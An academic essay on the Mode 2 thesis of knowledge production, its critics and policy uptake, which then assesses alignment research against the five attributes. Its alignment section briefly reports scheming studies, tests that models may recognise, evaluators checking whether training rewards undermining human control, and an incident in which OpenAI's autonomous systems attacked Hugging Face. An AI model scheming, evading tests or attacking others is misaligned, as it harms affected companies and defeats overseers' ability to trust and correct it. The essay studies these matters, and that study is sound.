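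The book's funding is stronger evidence. Elzinga (2003) reports in *Some Current Changes in the Conditions of Research* that the Swedish Council for Planning and Coordination of Research sponsored the work behind the book, and the copyright page names the council as the holder. The council was a public agency whose tasks included encouraging research across disciplines and on problems in society. An agency that promoted this kind of research therefore paid for a book reporting that such research was growing.

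That doesn't show that the council asked for this conclusion. It may have wanted an open enquiry, and all six authors had built their careers outside Sweden.

An interest would not refute the thesis either. A drug may work even though the company that makes it has an interest in the trial, and doctors deal with that interest by checking the trial's design and data. But an interest matters more when there is little to check. The 1994 book has many examples and almost no data, so readers have to trust that the authors chose typical examples. People who advise governments on science will tend to know most about the fields that governments care about, and Weingart thought the authors had generalised from those fields.

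Shinn's main complaint was that political commitment had taken the place of theory and data. He wrote that the authors seemed to be believers in the arrival of a new social order, and that their book asked few questions and gave a great many answers. The subtitle of the English version of his article, *The Triple Helix and New Production of Knowledge* (2002), is "Prepackaged Thinking on Science and Technology". (His theoretical objection, that the thesis uses no established account of society, would hold even if the authors had no politics at all.)

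His best evidence was what happened after 1994. If the authors had regarded the thesis as a hypothesis, they or their colleagues would probably have started collecting the missing data. Shinn found nobody doing so, and he thought the 2001 sequel again offered neither evidence nor directions for research.

But Shinn treated the rival Triple Helix model differently. He reported that the American National Science Foundation, NATO, the European Commission and the Brazilian authorities had all become involved in work on it, and that its supporters sometimes urged politicians and university administrators to rethink their policies. Yet he described these supporters as a team of careful experts, not a lobby, because they had produced many case studies. By his own standard, then, Mode 2's lack of data counted against it much more than its authors' connections did.

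### From "is" to "ought"

In the introduction to the 1994 book, Gibbons and colleagues wrote that "no judgement is made" on the value of the trends, but a few pages later they advised governments to make institutions more permeable. They wrote that it was now up to governments to "punch holes" in institutions that had once maintained their scientific capability. They also thought that governments in developing countries were still organising science on assumptions that no longer applied.

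David Hume pointed out that a statement about what people do does not by itself imply anything about what they should do. The advice to open up institutions therefore needs a further premise about what governments want. Gibbons and colleagues supplied one when they wrote of managing competition and collaboration to national advantage. If a government wants a competitive economy, and competitive economies depend on Mode 2, it has a reason to follow the advice. A government that cared more about independent universities could accept the same description and resist the trend.

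Calling the change "irreversible" makes adapting to it seem the only sensible response, even though no one has argued that the change is good. Much of the book's practical advice therefore depends on a prediction that later figures on collaboration with companies did not clearly support.

Gibbons later wrote, in *What kind of university?*, that the crucial questions for universities had less to do with being a research or a teaching institution than with "deciding on what modes of knowledge production to invest resources". This is reasonable advice, but it treats the balance between the two modes as something universities can choose.

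In 2003, nine years after the first book, Nowotny and two of her co-authors wrote that Mode 2 is not only a concept, but that "it is also a project". They meant that other people had taken over the idea and were developing it for their own purposes, some of which the three might dislike. Quoted alone, the remark seems to confirm the charge of advocacy, but its meaning is narrower in the full sentence, which
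 describes Mode 2 as an example of the social distribution of knowledge that it seeks to describe.

The remark is still hard to reconcile with the neutral stance of the 1994 book, since someone who only observes a trend would not usually call the description a project. It is weaker evidence of what all six authors intended when they wrote that book.

Nowotny and colleagues also criticised some of the changes they described. They thought that government attempts to align research funding with market priorities would probably reduce diversity and creativity. They also worried that universities would keep commercially valuable results secret, making those results harder for other scientists to refute. These criticisms fit poorly with Shinn's suspicion that the thesis quietly favoured globalisation. Elzinga more accurately read the authors as ambivalent, since they accepted globalisation but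 wanted stronger controls on behalf of civil society.

The physicist Richard Jones put more of the responsibility on readers. In *Mode 2 and its discontents* (2008), he observed that nobody had a watertight technical definition of nanotechnology, and he defined it sociologically as "the application of mode 2 values to the physical sciences". Nanotechnology grew out of solid-state physics and physical chemistry, where researchers had set their own agenda. In the new field, people started with a possible use, formed temporary networks across disciplines and considered whether the results would be profitable or acceptable to the public.

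Jones accepted that proponents of the thesis had presented themselves as neutral observers, but he thought a description of how science is done could easily become a claim about how it ought to be done. Governments and companies used the thesis to plan for faster economic returns from science. Campaigners for democratic accountability used it to press scientists to consider the social setting of their work. A profitable product would satisfy the first group but not necessarily the second, so Jones concluded that how to bring science closer to society is a political question. If the same description can support opposing programmes, it can't be disguised advocacy for only one of them.

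He found a similar confusion among opponents of Mode 2. They often defended undirected research by listing its useful results, such as the laser and the magnetic effect that improved computer hard disks. In arguing this way, they accepted that science should produce useful things and disputed only the best way to get them. Someone who thinks universities should pursue knowledge for its own sake needs a different argument.

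Some readers still take the thesis as a recommendation. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of scientific norms in AI, reads Gibbons and colleagues as arguing that science should move beyond the modern university. The 1994 introduction does not go that far, but its advice to governments makes this reading understandable.

### Godin's charge of performative history

Godin's accusation goes further, because it concerns what the thesis did as well as what it recommended. A performative description helps bring about the state of affairs it says already exists. The Mode 2 thesis is performative history in this sense, because policymakers who believe that an old mode is giving way to a new one may fund the new mode and so make the thesis look correct.

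According to Brandão and Bagattolli, Godin later wrote that a conceptual framework for science policy usually identifies a problem, explains how it arose, offers evidence (often statistics) and recommends action. The 1994 introduction fits this pattern except for the statistics. It describes familiar institutions as no longer adequate, attributes this to growth in the supply of knowledge and the demand for it, and recommends making institutions more permeable. Godin also thought that theorists call their ideas "models" because policymakers have little interest in theory and associate models with action.

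Elzinga gives an older example of how a description can shape research. In the early 1960s, the OECD needed definitions to compare what its members spent on science. Its *Frascati Manual* divided research into basic research, applied research and product development. It treated basic research as driven by curiosity and free from steering, and the other two as determined by outside demands. Many countries had councils for basic research and separate agencies under government departments for applied work. Anyone who then examined a national research system would have found basic and applied research separated, partly because officials funded and counted them separately.

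So the standard description of Mode 1 was also performative. Elzinga makes the comparison himself, and calls the new models no less reductionist than the old ones. He thinks a continuous stream of workshops and conferences had turned the new models into "self-fulfilling prophecies" in some policy circles. This is a limited claim, because officials can adopt a new way of talking without any change in the laboratories they fund. He names the places where officials and academics met, but he doesn't trace any particular decision to the thesis.

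The order of events also limits what the thesis can have caused. In Elzinga's history, OECD governments were already steering research towards social and economic needs in the 1970s and promoting new technologies in the 1980s. Britain published *Realising Our Potential*, a white paper that tied science policy to economic needs, in 1993, a year before *The New Production of Knowledge* came out. Almost all of the growth in joint papers by Canadian companies and universities between 1980 and 1995 came too early to be a result of the book.

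In these countries, the thesis more plausibly helped governments to justify what they were already doing. The Swedish policy study *leveraging science for innovation* (2007) classes Mode 2, the Triple Helix and the theory of innovation systems as "legitimating narratives". Leydesdorff similarly argued in *The Triple Helix Model and the study of Knowledge Based Inovation Systems* (2009) that analysts try to stabilise a picture of a complicated and changing system by choosing one perspective, and that the illusion of a stable object may help policy advisers to legitimate their policies. The same objection applies to the Triple Helix model, which he helped to create.

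A performative description that succeeds becomes true. Robert Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors believe it and withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. If the Mode 2 thesis had worked this way, Mode 2 would now exist, but the thesis would be wrong about why, because the main cause would be policymakers' belief in the trend rather than growing supply and demand. Mode 2 would also be easier to reverse, since governments could change the funding rules again.

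Establishing this would require evidence for each step. Officials would have to know the thesis, change a rule because of it and not merely cite it afterwards, and researchers would have to work differently as a result. A comparison with a similar country where officials ignored the thesis would help to show what would have happened anyway. (The same steps apply to any young field whose members describe it to funders, including alignment research.)

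The authors had a good opportunity to examine Godin's accusation in November 2009, when a small group from universities and government met at Noors Slott in Sweden to discuss the two books. But according to *Revisiting Mode 2 at Noors Slott* (Gibbons, Limoges and Scott, 2011), the aim was less to determine the books' impact on science and policy than to find out what the authors had overlooked. That aim suggests scholarship more than campaigning, but it left the accusation largely unexamined.

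Shinn asked whether *Re-Thinking Science* might open the way to neo-corporatism, meaning a society whose scientific, industrial and political institutions had merged. He feared that a totalitarian political force could easily take control of such a society. The worry is sensible, because a university that can refuse a ministry's order is a useful safeguard. But he put it as a question, and gave no case in which blurring the borders between these institutions had led to such an outcome. He also thought that any contribution by the book's authors would be inadvertent, so his warning does not support the accusation that they were hiding a political aim.

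### South African higher education

South Africa is a good case for studying the Mode 2 thesis's effect on policy. When apartheid ended in 1994, the new government had to reorganise a university system that had excluded most of the population. A small and influential group of policy scholars took up the thesis almost immediately. The National Commission on Higher Education commissioned papers about knowledge in 1995 and reported in 1996. Two white papers, on science and technology in 1996 and on higher education in 1997, used the same ideas. Their drafters treated the new mode of knowledge production as a fact and wanted planning, programmes and funding to move towards it.

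Gibbons wrote a chapter on the policy implications for government in *Changing Modes* (2000), a collection from the South African publisher HSRC Press that also listed the attributes of Mode 2 in an appendix. This is close to what Godin meant by performative writing, because Gibbons had helped write the description and was now advising on how to act on it. The collection also included some criticism. Arie Rip, who doubted that the attributes cohere, contributed a chapter on fashions in ideas about research.

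The first step in the performative argument is therefore well supported, since policymakers knew the thesis and used it. It is less certain that the thesis changed their decisions. South Africa had a severe skills shortage, and its universities were under pressure to admit more students and teach subjects that would help the country develop. A government in that position would probably have asked for more useful research even without reading Gibbons.

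*Neither ivory towers nor corporate universities* (2002) attributes the influence of the thesis to competing readings of it. Liberal and critical writers on higher education could both use Mode 2 to support their own idea of transformation. An idea open to such different readings can appear in many policy documents without settling what anyone should do. The article also objects that the thesis had little to offer on existing inequalities or on ways to reform universities without making them more like corporations. Apartheid had left some universities with far fewer researchers and laboratories than others, and the claim that knowledge is now widely distributed does nothing to correct that shortage.

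Waghid's *Knowledge production and higher education transformation in South Africa* is an example of how academics turned the description into a recommendation. Waghid begins with a worldwide shift towards problem-solving research, then argues that academics' community service should engage with real problems in society, with Mode 2 supplementing Mode 1. The recommendation may well be right, but the needs of South African society are a better reason for it than the worldwide shift, and would be just as good a reason without it.

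There is less evidence that research and teaching changed. In 1999 and 2000, the engineering faculty at the University of Durban-Westville, a historically black university, considered what the thesis implied for a proposed partnership with industry. Entrenched rules and habits threatened to undermine the restructuring, even though it seemed to be in the students' interest. The state also continued to subsidize universities for articles in accredited journals, so South African academics had much the same mixed incentives as the Dutch scientists whose evaluators counted papers while funders asked for relevance.

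The Mode 2 label clearly changed the vocabulary of South African policy, and it encouraged at least one faculty to consider reorganising. A stronger conclusion would need data from before and after 1997, such as how many research projects involved outside partners and whether those partners helped judge the results.

### Management research and "Mode 0"

Management researchers welcomed the thesis for a different reason. According to Nowotny and colleagues, they wanted to escape the condescension of more established disciplines. Academics in those disciplines could dismiss research done with managers as mere consultancy, but management researchers could use the thesis to present their closeness to companies as a feature of a new kind of knowledge. By the late 1990s, some British management scholars were recommending Mode 2 as a model for their whole field.

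The idea also reached companies. Nowotny and colleagues mention global accountancy firms that made Mode 2 central to their new "Centres for Business Knowledge". A new centre is a change in organisation, but large firms already had good reasons to collect what their consultants learned from clients. The thesis may have supplied only the explanation for what the centres did.

There were also real experiments, such as the management programme that Jacob described, but even there staff continued to respect academic seniority. Management scholars also conducted much of their debate about Mode 2 in journals refereed by other academics. That the end of disciplinary quality control was announced in refereed papers suggests that it had not ended.

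*Journals à la mode?* reviews twenty years of this debate from the standpoint of the management journal *Organization*. It criticises the many works that continued to claim that Mode 2 was displacing Mode 1. It mainly argues that both modes conceal an older one, "Mode 0", in which knowledge production rests on relations of power and patronage. Mode 0 has existed for centuries, and the article predicts that it will outlast Mode 1.

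In 1610, for example, Galileo named the four moons he had discovered around Jupiter after the Medici, the ruling family of Florence, and he soon had a well-paid post at their court. His work had little to do with a discipline in the modern sense, and nobody had negotiated over it with the public. The useful questions are who paid him and what they received in return.

The same questions apply to a business school that depends on companies for donations, consultancy fees and students. If the school starts a research programme with a donor, a supporter of Mode 2 will notice that the programme addresses a practical problem with a mixed team. Someone looking for Mode 0 will ask whether the researchers could publish a finding that embarrassed the company. The five attributes omit this important question, which also applies to *The New Production of Knowledge*, whose patron was the Swedish council.

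Nearly all research has someone who pays for it, but scientists depend on their funders in very different ways. Depending on a prince who rewards a favourite is unlike depending on a research council that follows the advice of anonymous referees. Unless the term Mode 0 distinguishes between these cases, it will apply almost everywhere and explain very little. Supporters of Mode 0 would need to say what research without patronage looks like, just as supporters of Mode 2 need to say how many of its attributes are enough for research to qualify.

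### Why the thesis spread

To find out who was using the thesis, Shinn searched the Social Science Citation Index, a database of references in social science journals. He found 98 references to *The New Production of Knowledge* between January 1995 and June 1999. There were 8 in 1995, 16 in 1996, 15 in 1997, 30 in 1998 and 29 in the first half of 1999, so interest was growing quickly. The references came from fields such as political science, psychology and the sociology of science, and were especially common in education journals. He also found about thirty web pages on the subject, and education was again the main theme.

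The concentration of citations in education fits the accusation that the thesis suited its audience. Education researchers and university administrators needed an account of what universities were for, and the book offered one that made reform seem urgent. But the book also discusses the expansion of universities at length, so education journals would probably have cited it even if its thesis had not suited their readers.

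The authors seem to have done little to promote the thesis online. Shinn noted that they had only a marginal part in the Mode 2 websites he found, whereas Leydesdorff appeared to be involved in most of those about the Triple Helix. He compared the spread of Mode 2 to people rushing to join a bandwagon. This comparison supports the fourth accusation, but it also suggests that much of the promotion came from people other than the authors.

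The same search found only one reference to the Triple Helix from January 1996 to June 1999, although its supporters had organised large international conferences and published many articles. Both ideas appealed to officials who wanted universities to work with industry, so that appeal can't explain the whole difference. A simpler reason, which Shinn mentioned, is that Mode 2 had a single book that was easy to cite, while the Triple Helix emerged gradually across many articles and chapters. In *The Knowledge-Based Economy and the Triple Helix Model* (2012), Leydesdorff suggested that policymakers liked Mode 2 because it claimed to take in all the other perspectives, including that of the market.

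Citation counts include critics' references as well as supporters', so an article attacking the book would have added to its total. Shinn suggested that in the social sciences, frequent citation may be a better sign of evocative language and sweeping generalisation than of careful measurement. This may be true of Mode 2, but the count alone can't show it, because social scientists also cite careful work.

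Shinn estimated that over 90 per cent of the audience for Mode 2 was in the global North, mainly in Western Europe and the United States, compared with almost 65 per cent for the Triple Helix. The Triple Helix figure came from attendance at conferences, including one in Rio de Janeiro, so the two percentages may not be comparable. The citation index also covered European and North American journals much better than African or Latin American ones.

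South African officials built the thesis into national policy during the years that Shinn studied, but an index of journal articles does not include policy white papers. Vessuri, writing in Venezuela in 2000, also discussed what the book meant for developing countries. She noticed its "managerial idiom", which may help explain its appeal to administrators, and remarked that its criticism of established science was not new. The thesis may have had considerable political influence in the South even if it had few academic readers there.

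Nowotny and colleagues thought people welcomed or resisted the thesis according to what they stood to gain or lose. Its supporters included researchers at newer universities and outside the academic system, while the sceptics feared for their autonomy and the quality of science. In the longer version of the article, Nowotny and colleagues added that the book had sold well and that readers had reduced it to "almost a slogan". They thought they had no right to complain, since they had argued that knowledge no longer belongs to its academic producers.

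If this account is right, so is most of the fourth accusation, but the account also applies to the critics. A physics professor who rejects Mode 2 may be defending a research budget, just as an official who accepts it may be defending a policy. If interests explain both reactions, neither the popularity of the thesis nor the resistance to it is strong evidence about whether it is true.

Nowotny and colleagues compared their experience with that of Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) excited social scientists more than natural scientists and met the most resistance in his own discipline, physics. The comparison is fair regarding reception, but *The New Production of Knowledge* gave readers much less to check. Kuhn had argued from episodes in the history of science, such as Lavoisier's work on oxygen, and a physicist who disliked his conclusions could check those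 episodes for mistakes.

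## How far alignment research has the five attributes

Nobody seems to have argued at length that alignment research is Mode 2. The closest studies are *Towards Industrial Convergence*, which tests for Mode 2 in AI research generally, and *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which scores papers about large language models on all five attributes. The assessment below therefore applies the definition Gibbons and colleagues gave in 1994 directly to alignment research.

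Much of the evidence is about "AI safety", a wider term than "alignment", so it matters where the field ends. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, including company procedures and government standards, and "alignment" for the technical problem of keeping very capable systems compatible with human values. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that counting all research meant to reduce harm from AI as AI safety conflicts with how people in the field talk. That broad definition would include a study of hiring software that discriminates against older applicants, and would make the field look more responsive to the public than a definition limited to work on controlling advanced systems.

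### Context of application

Alignment research started as theory about machines that nobody had built. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a magazine report, the field grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Nobody could apply this work because there was no system to try it on.

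Much of the field now studies models that companies are training or already using. In November 2026 the evaluation group Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

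Alignment research is more than applied science, because much of the science it needs does not exist yet. Navaie points out that most AI research has to show what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what a system will not do. A success rate of 99.9 per cent is not enough if the remaining 0.1 per cent includes a catastrophe, and researchers can't responsibly cause the catastrophe to see how it happens. The engineers of the hypersonic aircraft had similar trouble with testing, but alignment researchers have the further problem that an AI model may behave well only because it has recognised a test.

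The setting in which people use a model is also part of the problem. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is safe therefore has to study the company too. (Apollo Research was hoping to do this kind of work, so it had an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound.)

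Some researchers also work on theory that has no present use, such as what it means for a system to have a goal or how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. They hope the results will eventually matter for real systems, but a theorem about ideal reasoners has no users yet who could negotiate over the work.

The size of the theoretical part is hard to estimate. Navaie sampled a small number of alignment papers, but only from four areas that mostly deal with existing kinds of model: training on human feedback, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, the study of models' internal workings, and robustness. The context of application fits these areas well, and fits work inside companies best.

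### Transdisciplinarity

Alignment research takes most of its methods from machine learning and took many of its first questions from philosophy. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) also traces the field's foundations to effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future), and the study of risks to human survival.

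Alignment research also has the beginnings of the common framework that transdisciplinarity requires. For example, its researchers use "scheming" to mean that a model pursues aims of its own while hiding them from its developers. Studying scheming requires a partly philosophical account of what it means for a model to have an aim, as well as computer science experiments on trained models, and neither is much use without the other.

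But researchers from other disciplines have complained that the field ignores what they already know. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming with attempts about fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers wanted to find language and over-interpreted what they saw, and the paper warns that people who already fear rogue AI could make the same mistake. Specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, similarly complain that newcomers who study models' internal workings avoid the established conferences and reinvent existing methods.

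"Without resting on existing disciplines" can therefore mean going beyond the disciplines or not having read them. The ape paper is encouraging because it brought an old lesson from animal psychology into the debate, but it also suggests that the lesson had not been part of the common framework.

Ahmed and colleagues note that observers often see AI safety as opposed to "AI ethics", a community of researchers and activists who focus on well-documented harms that AI already causes. Many of the people who know most about how AI affects ordinary users therefore work outside the field. Navaie wants alignment research to combine open science, safety engineering, the philosophy of science and quantitative risk analysis, and argues that none of the four is sufficient alone. This proposal for a shared framework implies that the field doesn't yet have one.

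Xu and colleagues studied research on language models in general. They paired one paper on these models by each of 7,106 researchers with that researcher's most similar earlier paper. They then used an AI model to label each paper, from its abstract, as Mode 1 or Mode 2 on every attribute. Among computer scientists, the share labelled transdisciplinary rose from 19 per cent of the earlier papers to 29 per cent of the papers on language models. Among the other researchers, mainly in medicine, psychology and biology, it rose from 15 to 32 per cent.

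Xu and colleagues probably overestimate these increases. They gave the AI model pairs of labelled examples. In the pair they describe, the earlier paper is labelled Mode 1 on all five attributes, while the paper about language models is labelled Mode 2 on four. The AI model could therefore have learned to treat any mention of language models as a sign of Mode 2. The researchers' definition is also looser than the original, because a paper only has to combine theories and methods from several disciplines to qualify. Even so, more than two thirds of the computer scientists' papers did not qualify.

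Alignment research is therefore a mixed case. It has questions and concepts that did not come from any single discipline, but most of its daily work is machine learning.

### Diversity of sites

Alignment research fits the third attribute much better. Researchers work on alignment at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, universities such as Berkeley and Montreal, and government institutes. They also publish on internet forums, mainly LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum.

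These organisations work together regularly. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of its unreleased models since GPT-4. It named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Management consultants, whom the Mode 2 authors expected to see in research, are also involved. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI.

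The prediction that universities would become only one part of knowledge production looks right for alignment research. Transformer reports that companies and nonprofits increasingly do the research, because they have more money and can move faster. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and a doctoral student in computer science earned about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Universities are not disappearing, though. Academics used to dismiss alignment as a fringe subject, but students now want to work on it, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

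Alignment researchers are less diverse than the organisations they work for. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A count of organisations would therefore include four sites linked to one person. Many researchers also live in the same few places around San Francisco and London and know one another socially.

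Ahmed and colleagues call the result an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four places where it forms: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Its members then spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Gibbons and colleagues described Mode 2 networks that outlast any particular project, and this community is a good example. But they also expected people at different sites to bring different points of view, which is less likely when those people have read the same books and forums.

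### What companies change in joint research

If work at many sites were producing one new mode of research, academic and company researchers should be starting to work alike. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard tested this by comparing how academic, industrial and mixed teams chose topics, published papers and maintained their code. The sample was 9,253 papers on computer vision, natural language processing, classifiers and expert systems from Papers with Code, a website that links AI papers to their software.

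| Team | Share of papers | Share fully published |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 79.5% | 23.2% |
| Mixed | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| Industrial | 5.1% | 4.7% |

"Fully published" means that a paper went beyond its first online version to a journal or similar venue. The rates look low for all three groups, perhaps because the database records conference papers poorly, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves. Company researchers evidently don't need formal publication, and academics who work with them also formally publish less. Papers with at least one industrial author also took longer to reach full publication, at 1.17 years on average compared with 0.97 for the others.

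Companies also influenced the choice of topics. Academic teams covered a wider range of subjects, while teams with an industrial author combined subjects in more conventional ways. Teams that mixed academic and industrial authors made choices that resembled those of purely industrial teams. This counts against the idea that more diverse sites lead to more transdisciplinary research.

Industrial teams also provided more documentation and examples with their code, and their most popular projects had about 29 main contributors, compared with 17 for academic ones. Academics maintained their code at least as well and answered users' questions faster, but Houssard concluded that they still treated code as a supplement to the paper. Academic papers received more citations than purely industrial ones, whereas industrial code was more popular with programmers. Mixed teams had the most citations and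 the most popular code.

Houssard judged that these results do not show that Mode 2 has become a reality, and preferred the term "asymmetrical convergence", meaning that the two sides grow more alike but mainly on the companies' terms. The comparison can't fully establish that companies caused the change. A company may choose academics who already share its interests, and a strong research group may more easily attract both citations and a company partner. The test is also stricter than the Mode 2 thesis requires, because Gibbons and colleagues expected companies and universities to change in different ways.

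The study covers AI research in general, so its percentages don't apply to alignment research. Its "academic" group also includes nonprofits and government bodies, so a METR paper would count as academic. A similar study of alignment would have to count nonprofits separately, because they are one of the field's most distinctive features.

Counting papers can also be misleading. About 95 per cent of the papers in the sample had at least one author from the academic group, yet Houssard notes that companies built all ten of the largest AI models in 2023. This supports the old objection to Godin and Gingras that much Mode 2 research may never appear in a publication database.

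### Reflexivity

Alignment researchers think a great deal about social consequences. Many chose the field because they fear that advanced AI could harm or destroy humanity. They differ completely in this respect from the chemists who developed synthetic indigo.

There is much less evidence that the views of affected people shape the research. Funders and developers have more influence over what researchers study than the people who will live with the results. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Government agencies in the United States have shown little interest in paying for alignment research, so many nonprofits depend on a small circle of donors. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which says so, and the report is hardly flattering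 to it.)

Research on models' internal workings is one example of this influence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of sympathetic grantmakers. This is one critic's opinion, and researchers may simply think the subject is promising. But nobody has suggested that public demand made it popular.

A nonprofit funded by a small circle of donors can still publish findings that a company would prefer to keep quiet. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate incidents and assess risks. Independence from companies is valuable, but it does not make researchers accountable to the public.

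Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a technical community warned about AI before it built a broad coalition. The order matters for reflexivity because people who join a campaign after experts have defined the problem have less chance to redefine it. Someone who has lost a job to AI, for example, may care more about who controls the technology than about whether a model is scheming.

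Alignment research has included some experiments with public participation. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. The participants helped decide how a model should behave, but not what alignment researchers should study or what would count as evidence of safety. The AIDS activists who argued over the design of clinical trials did influence the equivalent decisions in medical research.

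Public opinion also has an indirect effect. After the attack on Hugging Face became widely known, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links the promise to public alarm and to a similar commitment by Anthropic. But the companies and the evaluators then negotiated the terms between themselves.

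Xu and colleagues report that the share of papers showing "social accountability" rose from 45 to 50 per cent among computer scientists and from 59 to 68 per cent among other researchers. They checked this by counting words such as "trust", "privacy" and "bias", although "bias" is also a technical term in statistics. Researchers can use all three words without speaking to anyone outside their laboratory, so these figures measure what researchers write about. Reflexivity in the full sense remains the weakest of the five attributes in alignment research.

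### Quality control

Alignment researchers often publish without waiting for journals or conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considered very long for research on the newest models. Researchers therefore post papers online before peer review, as most machine learning researchers now do, and some publish first on LessWrong. The academic David Krueger reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding conferences. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write conference papers, and they were too busy.

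Outsiders can comment on the forums, and discussions there are often quick and detailed. But to join the AI Alignment Forum, a person must win "significant trust" from existing members, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough. A Mode 1 discipline chooses its judges in much the same way. The forum has moved peer judgement out of the university but has not opened it to many other kinds of people.

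Company clearance does involve people other than researchers. A former OpenAI employee described a large system in which policy, communications and legal staff read papers and blog posts before publication. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and few were about whether it was right. In a second account, a former researcher said that claims about the benefits of AI faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Both accounts are anonymous and possibly from the same person, but they fit the incentives of a company with products to sell. A lawyer who asks for a passage to be removed adds to the range of people who control publication, but doesn't help anyone judge the quality of the research.

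Navaie looked for signs of stricter checking in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie coded the papers alone and proposes a new code of conduct to fix the problem, so a second coder would make the result more convincing. A larger study with two coders is under way.

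The measure is also strict, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. Navaie's result is better evidence that researchers don't arrange outside checks before publication than that nobody checks their work later. Worst-case results were spread just as unevenly across research areas. All four papers that reported them came from areas where the aim is to make a model fail, and none came from the areas that study training on human feedback or models' internal workings.

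The most important recent development is that outside assessors now work inside the companies. Under the older practice, companies gave evaluators access to a model and sometimes to confidential facts about it. For example, participating companies shared their most capable internal models with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

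In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they had company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic could require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

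OpenAI followed a month later with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat for a reward. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

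Under Apollo Research's terms, a company can keep considerable control without a veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing.

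Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles also give it time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit, but less obviously so for a finding about the company's general conduct.

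Embedded assessment widens quality control in that outsiders can now examine how a company trains and monitors its models, and can publish an opinion that the company dislikes. METR's reports have already affected public debate. According to NPR, one report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models led some people to call for regulation.

But most of the assessors are alignment researchers, and some have worked with the companies for years. They bring independence more than a different kind of judgement, though Accenture may be a partial exception, since Anthropic expects it to contribute its knowledge of how businesses use AI. The British research councils went further in seeking different kinds of judgement by putting "user" representatives beside scientists. The public's role in these assessments is limited to reading the reports.

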